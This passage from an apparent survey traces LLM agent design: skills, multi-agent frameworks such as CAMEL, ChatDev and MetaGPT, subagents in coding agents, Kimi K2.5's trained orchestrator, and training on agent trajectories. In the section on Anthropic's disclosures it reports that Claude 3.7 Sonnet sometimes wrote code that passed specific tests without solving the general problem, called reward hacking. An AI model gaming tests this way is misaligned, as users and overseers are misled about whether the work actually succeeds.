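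The link between Voyager and Agent Skills is a resemblance on the scale of influence, since "skill" is an ordinary word for both to use. Anthropic's engineers sometimes credit research, as Rajasekaran did with generative adversarial networks, so the lack of credit here counts slightly against a direct link. It doesn't rule one out, since Voyager was well known by 2025 and a launch post isn't expected to cite its influences as a research paper is. But even without the paper, a team whose agent could already write and run files had a simple reason to save useful scripts.

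## From role-playing agent teams to orchestrators and subagents

Skills give a single agent more procedures to use. In another group of papers from 2023, several agents shared the work, usually under assigned job titles, and talked to each other. Commercial products now use several agents too, but in most of them a main agent assigns limited tasks and the others report only to it.

### Agents in conversation

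Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built CAMEL to replace the person who has to keep prompting a chat model. The user supplies only an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a stock trading bot, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate model call first turns the idea into a more specific task, which is to monitor social media comments about a stock and trade on their sentiment. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, such as installing the necessary libraries, and the programmer replies with a solution and asks for the next request. GPT-3.5 Turbo plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

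These conversations often went wrong. The programmer might start giving the orders, or promise to do something and never do it. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. The researchers added rules against these behaviors to the prompts and stopped every conversation after 40 messages.

In a blind comparison, people preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and a single answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 10.4%. But CAMEL's solution came from a whole conversation between two role-playing agents, and GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the summary that people read. The result therefore doesn't show that two agents are better than one model doing the same amount of work.

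AutoGen, led by Microsoft Research, made such conversations programmable. An AutoGen agent can be a language model, a person, a program that runs code, or a combination of these. In the basic pair, an assistant writes code and a "user proxy" runs it and returns the result. The proxy doesn't need a model, so this pair is close to what is now called a single agent. In larger groups, a manager chooses who speaks next and sends each message to everyone. *AutoGen* reports that the basic pair beat GPT-4 alone on 120 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, while a debate among several agents did worse than GPT-4 alone.

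### Simulated software companies

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied CAMEL's prompting method to software development. It divides a project into design, coding and testing, and assigns a pair of agents to each subtask, such as a programmer and a reviewer. The agent doing the work can ask for details before it answers. Only the solutions pass from one phase to the next, because the full conversation would not fit in the context windows of the models of the time.

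MetaGPT, published a month later, replaced most of the conversation with documents. Its developers compared free conversation to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Each agent puts its documents in a shared pool and reads the ones its role needs. The appendix to *MetaGPT* follows a request for a Python program that lets the user draw an image:

| Role | Works from | Produces |
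| --- | --- | --- |
| Product manager | The user's request | Goals, user stories and a comparison with existing programs |
| Architect | The requirements | A choice of libraries, a list of files and diagrams of the program |
| Project manager | The design | A separate task for each file |
| Engineer | The tasks and the design | Code, including a button for choosing a colour |
| Quality engineer | The code | Tests, for example that the initial colour is black |

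The documents in the appendix don't match the request. The requirements describe a colour meter, which displays the colour values of the pixel under the cursor, and the architect plans one and calls the requirement clear, but the captions and final screenshot show a "Drawing App". The developers may have mixed documents from two runs, so this is poor evidence that MetaGPT misunderstood the task. The example still shows a weakness of the design, because an agent that works from the previous document may never notice a mistake in it. The tests in the example check the colour button but don't check that drawing works.

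*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) found a related problem when it used the original MetaGPT code as a baseline. Because each role worked from the previous role's output, files ended up where the architect had planned, even if the task required them elsewhere.

MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But when MetaGPT's developers ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72.4% and 81.2%, depending on the prompt and how they extracted the code. Letting the engineer agent run its code and fix errors added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, which would otherwise have been 81.7%, about the same as GPT-4's best average. The simulated company therefore seems to have added almost nothing on HumanEval's short functions.

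The evidence for roles is stronger on larger programs, though the samples are tiny. In a test on two tasks, MetaGPT's engineer agent scored 1 out of 4 on its own (the code didn't work) and 4 when it worked with the product manager, architect and project manager. The average cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But the engineer was designed to receive detailed plans, so it may do worse alone than a good single agent would.

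The developers of MetaGPT and ChatDev each reported that their own system did better. On seven projects, MetaGPT's developers gave its programs an average score of 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, reported that 88.0% of its programs ran, compared with 41.5% of MetaGPT's. Each team chose its own tasks and measures, so neither result establishes which system is better.

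### What a subagent does

In current coding agents, a subagent usually works like a tool. The main agent writes a task, and the harness starts a new model run to carry it out. Suppose the main agent is fixing auth.ts and needs to know where the project checks whether a session has expired:

1. The main agent calls the subagent tool with a short task: find every such check, report the files and line numbers, and edit nothing.
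2. The harness starts the subagent with this task and an otherwise fresh context.
3. The subagent runs its own loop and reads 40 files, a total of 80,000 tokens.
4. It returns a report of 300 tokens, and the main agent continues with the edit.

If the main agent had read the files itself and then made 20 more calls, it would have sent those 80,000 tokens 20 times, or 1.6 million in total. The subagent's report adds only 6,000. The subagent's own calls also cost money, which reduces the saving, but the main agent keeps most of its context free.

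Liu and colleagues give this as the reason subagents in Claude Code return only a summary. The design was in use by June 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote in a short post, *Anthropic*, that he knew from reverse engineering that Claude Code handed research tasks to a subagent through a tool call. By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues considered Claude Code's orchestration the most developed of the eleven harnesses they studied. Aider, at the other extreme, has only one agent by design.

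Agents' job titles have become less important. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), by a developer of agents, describes how general agents for planning, execution and temporary subtasks replaced hand-made roles such as "The SQL Specialist". The calling agent now writes the subtask's prompt as it works. Agents have also mostly stopped conversing openly. They still divide the work and, as in MetaGPT, pass on a finished result instead of the discussion behind it.

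### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same design in a product that searches the web. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once to investigate different parts of the question. Once they report back, it asks for more research or finishes, and a separate agent adds the citations.

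The lead agent needed detailed instructions on how to delegate. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic therefore had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also added rules for how many agents and tool calls to use, such as one agent and 3 to 10 calls for a simple fact.

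On Anthropic's internal test, a team in which Claude Opus 4 led and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and succeeded, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. Anthropic doesn't give either system's score, and outsiders can't repeat the test.

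The system also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The 90.2% came from a different test, and a correlation doesn't show that extra tokens caused the better results. But Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A fairer comparison would have given the single agent as many tokens as the multi-agent system.

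Anthropic limited its recommendation to valuable tasks that divide into independent parts. It considered most coding tasks a poor fit because their parts depend on each other more than those of research tasks do.

### Cognition's objection

One day before Anthropic's post, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argued against multi-agent systems. Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines an agent that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that doesn't move as it should. The main agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

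Copying the original request to both subagents doesn't fully solve this, because the request may depend on earlier conversation and on what the main agent has already found. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of the work. Even then, agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, and may draw the bird and the background in different styles. He concludes that developers should normally use one agent that does everything in order, and shorten its history when it gets too long. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) illustrates the objection with the telephone game, which MetaGPT's developers had also used to argue for documents.

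The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Yan accepted Claude Code's subagents, which at the time never ran in parallel with the main agent and usually answered questions without writing code. Anthropic's research subagents also only gathered information, and conflicting reports are easier to reconcile than conflicting edits. However, Yan gave no measurements, and his main example is hypothetical.

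In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (April 2026) reported that some multi-agent designs now worked at Cognition, as long as one agent did the writing and the others contributed advice. The clearest success was a reviewer, similar to Anthropic's separate evaluator. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best without any of Devin's context, which seems to contradict Yan's advice to share everything. Yan explains that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions is more likely to question them. Devin then uses its own context to decide which findings to act on.

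A second design let a cheap model call a stronger one for help. It worked poorly with Cognition's SWE-1.5 model, which was bad at detecting when it needed help, but well when both models were strong. Devin can also manage other Devins, each working on a piece of a larger project. These pieces can include separate code changes, which loosens the single-writer rule. Yan still regards free negotiation among many agents as "mostly a distraction".

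### Failure studies

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examines the causes of failure in systems including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Experts read records of more than 150 runs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification or system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The annotators agreed closely on the classifications (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Design problems were the largest group, so better communication alone would not have fixed these systems. However, the study did not compare them with matching single agents, and some of the failures, such as stopping too early, also occur when an agent works alone.

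*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the comparison that Anthropic's test lacked. It tested single agents and four multi-agent designs in 180 configurations, with standardised tools and token budgets. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
| --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | About 81% better with a central coordinator |
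| Web browsing | 9.2% better when agents communicated directly, 0.2% better with a central coordinator |
| Step-by-step planning | 39% to 70% worse with every multi-agent design |

The financial tasks divided easily into parts, whereas each step of the planning tasks depended on the one before. Extra agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The web result suggests that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from the larger budget, although the two tests used different models and questions.

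### Kimi K2.5: learning to delegate

The orchestrators at Anthropic and Cognition depend heavily on prompts. Moonshot AI instead trained its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to decide when to start subagents and what tasks to give them. The model can run up to 100 subagents without anyone defining their roles in advance.

Moonshot used reinforcement learning but updated only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. If all of them had changed at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from the division of work or from a subagent's mistake. Early in training the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot gave it an extra reward for working in parallel and later phased this out. To measure speed, it counted only the longest chain of work at each stage:

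critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜ,ᵢ)

Here mₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes at stage t, and sₜ,ᵢ is the number taken by subagent i. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 30 plus the orchestrator's own steps. Starting more subagents therefore lowers the count only if it shortens the longest chain of steps.

Moonshot reports that the swarm finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. But a single agent that cleared old material from its context scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require subagents. The swarm's main advantage on this test may have been speed.

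### Frameworks or limited context

The published frameworks influenced each other, since ChatDev used CAMEL's prompting method. The engineers behind commercial agents also knew about them. Yan cites MetaGPT as an early attempt at collaboration and names AutoGen as a library that promotes the wrong way to build agents. He thus acknowledges a kind of influence, but it led Cognition away from the published designs.

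Claude Code doesn't run on AutoGen or a similar framework, so the only evidence that such frameworks influenced its subagents is a resemblance. The closest precedent is an AutoGen feature that lets a model contact other agents through a function call. But a harness that already has tool calls can add a subagent as one more tool, so Anthropic's engineers could easily have come up with the design without AutoGen.

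The limited context window is a simpler explanation and has more support. Liu and colleagues call it the binding constraint on Claude Code, and Anthropic describes its research subagents as a way to compress what they read. ChatDev's developers dealt with the same limit in 2023 by passing on only the solutions, so the similar designs could have come from a shared problem.

Limited context space can't be the only reason to use subagents, because Claude Code still uses them even though the context window has grown to a million tokens in the Claude 4.6 models. Yan points out that a model can become less reliable as its context grows, even before the context is full. Subagents also save time. Anthropic says that running them and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

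## Agent runs as training material

Moonshot taught Kimi K2.5 to delegate by rewarding the results of the model's own runs. AI labs teach models to search, edit files and run tests in much the same way. They can train a model to imitate trajectories that people or a prompted agent produced, or let the model produce its own and reward the ones that succeed, and either approach can lead to absorption.

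### Browsing before ReAct

OpenAI trained a model to use a browser ten months before the ReAct paper appeared. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model read a summary that included the question and the current page, and replied with one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted.

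GPT-3 had not been trained to use the commands, so people first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the model to issue the command that a person had issued in the same situation. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose between two of the models' answers. They used most of these to train a reward model, which they used for reinforcement learning or to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers.

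People preferred the version with reinforcement learning to plain imitation 58% of the time. The figure was 68% for the version that picked the best of 64 answers. Combining the two methods added little, so the final system left out reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

WebGPT therefore acted and read the result in a cycle, but it wrote no thoughts between commands. It also depended on human demonstrations, 92% of which answered questions from a single Reddit forum for simple explanations.

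### Toolformer and FireAct

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, replaced the demonstrators with the model itself. At Meta, they gave GPT-J a few examples of tool calls and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. One sentence reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", and a useful call before "29%" asks a calculator for 400 / 1400. The program ran every call and kept it only if

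L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words when given the call and its result. L⁻ is its error with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower, and τ is a threshold. The calculator's answer makes "29%" easier to predict, so this call would probably stay. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text containing the remaining calls.

Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points on three sets of statements with a missing fact. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. But it could make only one tool call per question in these tests, so it could not search, read the result and search again.

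*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which Shunyu Yao co-authored, returned to training on agent trajectories. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer HotpotQA questions using ReAct and a Google search tool, and kept 500 runs that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these runs, similar to what STaR had done with reasoning alone. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

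| Model | Prompted with ReAct | Fine-tuned on 500 ReAct runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 39.2% |

The fine-tuned models needed no examples in the prompt, which cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. Fine-tuning also reduced the effect of a faulty tool. When half the searches returned nothing, fine-tuned GPT-3.5's score fell to 33.6%, while the prompted version's fell to 20.8%. GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt still scored higher than any of the fine-tuned models, at 42.0%.

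Chen and colleagues also converted chain-of-thought and Reflexion-style runs into ReAct's format. Adding chain-of-thought runs raised GPT-3.5 to 41.0%, partly because the model could then answer easy questions without searching. Their work documents the use of three published prompting methods to produce training data, though in a research experiment.

The gain depends on having enough good runs. The Llama models could not learn even the format from 200 runs. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) tried the same method with runs from ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on 162 runs did worse on HotpotQA than a ReAct prompt with six examples, but 283 runs were enough to beat the prompt on StrategyQA.

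### From a GitHub issue to a trained model

FireAct's tasks came with answers, and its only tool was a search engine. A coding agent also needs a project in which it can run commands. DeepSeek's report on its December 2025 model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes how the company produced such tasks in bulk. Combined with a few details from Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the process runs roughly as follows:

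1. Collect tasks. DeepSeek searched millions of GitHub issues, each paired with the code change that resolved it. It kept those with a reasonable description, a known fix and tests.
2. Build an environment. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 installs the software each project needs and gets its tests to run.
3. Check the task. The program applies the known fix. It keeps the task only if at least one failing test now passes and no passing test breaks.
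4. Run the agent. The model attempts each task several times, without seeing the fix.
5. Score each run. A run might earn 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. DeepSeek also penalises excessive length.
6. Update the model. The laboratory can fine-tune it on the successful runs, or use reinforcement learning to make successful runs more likely and failed ones less likely.
7. Replace the tasks. Alibaba removes tasks the model has mastered and adds harder ones.

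In step 6, both companies use versions of GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, that don't divide by the group's standard deviation when calculating a run's advantage.

For tasks with no equivalent on GitHub, DeepSeek had an agent invent the environment. In one task, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it. The agent writes that program along with the task, a database and the tools for querying it. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

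*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a team of agents that writes search questions. One agent constructs a question, others try to answer it, and a verifier keeps the question only if the reference answer is right and all the attempts are wrong. Fixed roles like these were therefore still useful for producing training data, though they had become less important in coding products. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes controlling the difficulty of such tasks as a problem that still recurs.

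### Which tokens the model learns from

A trajectory mixes text by two writers. The model writes the thoughts and tool calls, and the tools return web pages, files and test results. Training usually covers only the model's part. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ A log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to token xⱼ given everything before it. A is the run's advantage, or 1 when the model imitates a successful run. The mask mⱼ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. The tool's output stays in the context, so the model learns to use it when choosing its next action, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

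Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens while fixing auth.ts, and the tools return 30,000 tokens of code and test logs. Without a mask, about 94% of the terms in the sum would be for text that the harness supplies anyway. Worse, the model might learn to write a plausible test result instead of requesting the real one. Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the model did not choose the tool's words and the reward does not measure whether they were good.

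WebGPT already made this distinction, since its imitation training used only people's commands as labels. Toolformer apparently did not, since it used an ordinary language-modelling objective on text that included the tools' results. It relied on the program to interrupt the model before it could invent a result. Tongyi DeepResearch's fine-tuning stage uses the history as input and the thought and tool call as output. The formula for its reinforcement learning sums over whole trajectories and shows no mask, but the notation may just leave the mask out.

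### The open reports

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* acknowledges ReAct more clearly than any other report on a current agent. Alibaba calls the agent's architecture "fundamentally based on the vanilla ReAct" framework and credits Yao and colleagues. The agent's actions include searching, opening a page and running Python. Alibaba chose this format for its simplicity and argues that more elaborate frameworks may become obsolete as models improve. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), an outside evaluation, confirms that the released model writes its tool calls as text in a ReAct style rather than through OpenAI's function-calling interface.

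ReAct also shaped the training data. Alibaba had strong open models produce trajectories, filtered them, and fine-tuned its own model to write the next thought and tool call. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. ReAct's influence here counts as documented use, the highest grade on the scale. To fit long runs in the context, Alibaba added a second format in which the model keeps rewriting a short report and sees only that report, its latest action, and the result.

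DeepSeek's report does not cite the ReAct paper, although its model also alternates reasoning with tool calls. DeepSeek started with two kinds of data: reasoning without tools and tool use without reasoning. It then wrote a system prompt with a few lines telling the model to call tools several times during its reasoning. The model did not follow these instructions reliably, but it sometimes produced trajectories that combined reasoning and tool use, which reinforcement learning could build on. The instructions could have come from ReAct, from OpenAI's reasoning models or from DeepSeek's own engineers.

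DeepSeek-V3.2 still depends on its harness after training. It keeps its reasoning between tool calls but discards it when a new user message arrives. Some harnesses, including Roo Code, return tool results as user messages, so the model loses its reasoning at every step. DeepSeek recommends using the model without its reasoning mode in these harnesses.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale pipeline for agentic data, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Its abstract names no planning method. Later reports apply the approach to narrower work. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, the developers turned expert-reviewed scenarios from the semiconductor industry into environments, tasks and verified trajectories.

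Projects described as open do not always release their training material. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reports, among others, treat synthetic data as central to agent training but provide neither the datasets nor detailed instructions for making them. *Agent World Model* (2026) raises a similar criticism of DeepSeek's environments and those of another Tongyi project, and offers an open-source pipeline that generates 1,000 environments.

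### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI has described its agent training in outline. When it launched deep research in February 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and the product ran on a version of o3. Three months later, it described codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex, as a version of o3 trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Both descriptions fit the process in the open reports, but they leave out the number and source of the tasks, the exact rewards, and whether training began with trajectories from a prompted agent.

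Deep research also had a precedent inside OpenAI in WebGPT, which performed a similar task, so the company's engineers had less need of ReAct than most. Deep research plausibly descends from WebGPT, but the launch announcement doesn't establish this.

Anthropic gives even less detail about how it trained the models behind Claude Code. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, and reported in its system card that the model sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning, meaning that the model had found a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Passing tests therefore probably earned a reward during training. This evidence does not show which tasks Anthropic used or whether any published method supplied the trajectories.

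### Yao's argument about priors

*The Second Half* (2025), by ReAct's developer Yao, offers a general explanation of why this training works. It divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, or what the system knows before it starts. Researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm. Yao believes the priors mattered most and came from training on language, which has nothing to do with rewards.

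Reasoning links the two. An agent that can write thoughts has infinitely many extra options, none of which earns a reward by itself. Yao compares this to a choice between a box with a million dollars and an empty one, to which endless empty boxes are added. An agent with no prior knowledge could not pick out the useful thoughts, but a model trained on a large amount of human reasoning tends to produce useful thoughts, even on tasks it has never seen.

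The reports support part of Yao's argument. Nakano and colleagues called pre-trained models crucial in 2021, and Moonshot uses Yao's term on its Kimi product site, where it describes pre-training as the source of the "priors" for reinforcement learning. A model also needs some prior because, under GRPO, it learns nothing from tasks it never completes. Alibaba found that data quality and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which also agrees with Yao. However, DeepSeek needed several changes to GRPO to keep large-scale training stable.

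However, ordinary language training does not seem to be enough. Alibaba argues that general models lack a bias towards acting as agents, so it added a stage of "mid-training" on large amounts of synthetic agent data, including plans and first actions, before any reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Apple also argue, in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, that reinforcement learning needs such a stage to reach its full potential. The prior in these systems comes from both language training and extensive training in tool use.

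DeepSeek's experiments are a harder test of the claim about generalisation. Reinforcement learning on the invented tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools the model had not seen in that training, while reinforcement learning on search and coding alone did not. Training on one kind of agent work therefore did not automatically improve performance on others, and the variety of environments mattered. DeepSeek also ran the experiment on the invented tasks with the model's reasoning mode switched off, so the transfer did not require long written reasoning.

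DeepSeek also tested its finished model in both modes:

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| MCP-Universe (varied tools) | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.1% | 46.4% |
| MCP-Mark (varied tools) | 26.5% | 38.0% |

This comparison resembles the one in the ReAct paper between acting with reasoning and acting alone. Reasoning helped on every task, but it added only one point on software issues. The comparison probably understates the value of reasoning, because DeepSeek trained the model to work both with and without it, and the training with reasoning may also have improved the model's performance without it.

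None of these results separates the contribution of pre-training from that of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that pre-training data is too vast and uncontrolled to show where a behaviour came from. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, a theoretical paper, suggests that when long reasoning is rare in the training text, a model that only imitates the text struggles to learn from it, but rewards can make such reasoning common in the model's output. *Position*, a paper calling for reward-based pre-training, disagrees with Yao. It argues that reasoning learned from text transfers poorly to unfamiliar problems, and proposes using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason from scratch.

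Web text collected after 2022 is likely to include the ReAct paper, copies of its prompts and logs from agents built on it. A laboratory that never deliberately used ReAct could therefore have trained its model on examples of it. Part of the prior in Yao's argument would then come from published research.

### Benchmarks as training environments

Laboratories can use a benchmark in training more directly than a prompt. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, an environment and an automatic check. A good agent benchmark has all three, so a laboratory mainly has to use the score as a reward. A prompt has to be converted into trajectories first, and its wording can disappear once the model has learned from them. Prompts also go out of date faster. The six examples that suited PaLM in 2022 may not help a new model, but a repository with a failing test remains a usable task.

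DeepSeek's coding environments closely resemble SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers published in 2023. SWE-bench builds each task from a GitHub issue, the change that resolved it, and tests that fail before the change and pass after it. DeepSeek's tasks have the same parts and the same check. DeepSeek also abbreviates the tests that start to pass as "F2P", which matches SWE-bench's term "fail-to-pass". The matching term is some evidence that DeepSeek borrowed the design, but DeepSeek doesn't credit SWE-bench with it.

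*OpenForgeRL* (2026) uses agents to invent training tasks. The agents browse a pool that includes tasks from ZClawBench, a published benchmark, skills from a public collection called ClawHub, and 22,000 instructions from the AgentNet dataset. They then build an environment for each task, with mock websites, data and a script that scores success. The agents run on Anthropic's Agent SDK with Opus 4.6, so a commercial harness is now helping to produce training material for other models.

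A careful laboratory does not train on a benchmark's test questions, since the scores would then mean little. It can safely reuse the benchmark's method of building and checking tasks, but it still has to produce thousands more tasks. Some of that work does not require a published method, because software companies have their own repositories, tests and records of fixed bugs.

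## Who produced the influential methods: companies, universities or both

A company that adopts a published method may be using its own research. Google researchers wrote the chain-of-thought paper, for example, and a Princeton student finished ReAct at Google. The share of published work that came from companies depends on which papers one includes and how one classifies papers with both company and university authors.

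### Twenty papers

The table lists twenty papers. The first ten were chosen because they introduced a method for reasoning, planning or acting in 2022 or 2023 and because either Barbaste and colleagues or Rombaut name them when reviewing earlier work. This rule leaves out chain-of-thought and Voyager, so the other ten reflect a judgement about which further papers mattered most. Gorilla, one of the first ten, trained a model to write accurate calls to programming interfaces. "Frontier laboratory" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

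| Paper | Date | First author | Other affiliations | Frontier laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | Oct 2022 | Princeton | Google | Yes |
| Toolformer | Feb 2023 | Meta | Pompeu Fabra | Yes |
| Reflexion | Mar 2023 | Northeastern | MIT, Princeton | No |
| Plan-and-Solve | May 2023 | Singapore Management University | Three other universities | No |
| Tree of Thoughts | May 2023 | Princeton | Google DeepMind | Yes |
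| Gorilla | May 2023 | UC Berkeley | Microsoft | No |
| ChatDev | Jul 2023 | Tsinghua | Two other universities, ModelBest | No |
| MetaGPT | Aug 2023 | DeepWisdom | KAUST, UC Berkeley and others | No |
| AutoGen | Aug 2023 | Penn State | Microsoft, two other universities | No |
| LATS | Oct 2023 | Illinois | Lapis Labs | No |
| Chain-of-thought | Jan 2022 | Google | None | Yes |
| Self-consistency | Mar 2022 | Google | None | Yes |
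| STaR | Mar 2022 | Stanford | Google | Yes |
| Least-to-most | May 2022 | Google | None | Yes |
| "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | Tokyo | Google | Yes |
| Inner Monologue | Jul 2022 | Google | None | Yes |
| CAMEL | Mar 2023 | KAUST | None | No |
| Self-Refine | Mar 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Google, NVIDIA, Allen Institute for AI, two other universities | Yes |
| Voyager | May 2023 | NVIDIA and Caltech | Three other universities | No |
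| SWE-agent | May 2024 | Princeton | None | No |

Two papers required a judgment call about whether they had an industry author. ChatDev counts as having one because its conference version lists someone from the start-up ModelBest. LATS does not, because Lapis Labs, to which its first author also belonged, is a small research group.

### Three counting rules

| Rule | All twenty | First ten | Other ten |
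| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one author in industry | 15 (75%) | 7 | 8 |
| First author in industry | 7 (35%) | 2 | 5 |
| At least one author at a frontier laboratory | 10 (50%) | 3 | 7 |

University researchers led most of this work, and companies were involved in most of it too. Of the 20 papers, 11 have both university and company authors. Only four have no university author, and all four came from Google.

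The choice of papers affects the result as much as the rule does. Frontier laboratories took part in three of the first ten papers and seven of the other ten, mainly because the second group includes the early work on reasoning. If those reasoning papers were excluded as a different subject, the figure for the laboratories would be much lower.

No paper on the list has an author at OpenAI or Anthropic, although these companies make two of the best-known coding agents. The list excludes OpenAI's WebGPT because it appeared in December 2021, a month too early, and OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* because it is about grading a model's reasoning rather than planning. Of the ten papers with an author at a frontier laboratory, nine have an author at Google, and the tenth is Meta's Toolformer.

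All seven papers from 2022 have a Google author, but only three of the thirteen later ones have an author at any frontier laboratory. A likely reason is access to models. The largest PaLM model was available only inside Google when researchers there tested chain-of-thought and ReAct on it, whereas by 2023 anyone could pay to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as Reflexion, CAMEL and Voyager did. But six of the seven papers from 2022 were chosen for the list by judgement, so the selection may partly explain the pattern.

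### ReAct, Voyager and Reflexion

ReAct is a university paper by its first author's affiliation, and its history supports that classification. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Language Agents*, Yao says he had a prototype in about November 2021, before the chain-of-thought paper. He was working on text adventure games and wanted the agent to think as a human player does, but the games were too hard for it. He then interned at Google, which was more interested in practical tasks. He tried the same idea on Wikipedia questions and simpler games, and "it just worked".

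The idea for ReAct thus came from Princeton, while Google supplied the model and pushed the work towards tasks where the method could succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts a model as a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Applied to papers, that rule would classify ReAct as a company paper, because only two of its seven authors (29%) were at Princeton.

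Voyager is harder to classify because four of its eight authors, including the first, list both NVIDIA and a university. The count above includes it among the papers with a first author in industry. Counting it as a university paper instead would lower the industry share to 30%. Keeping it in industry and also counting ReAct as a Google paper, because of the internship, would raise the share to 40%.

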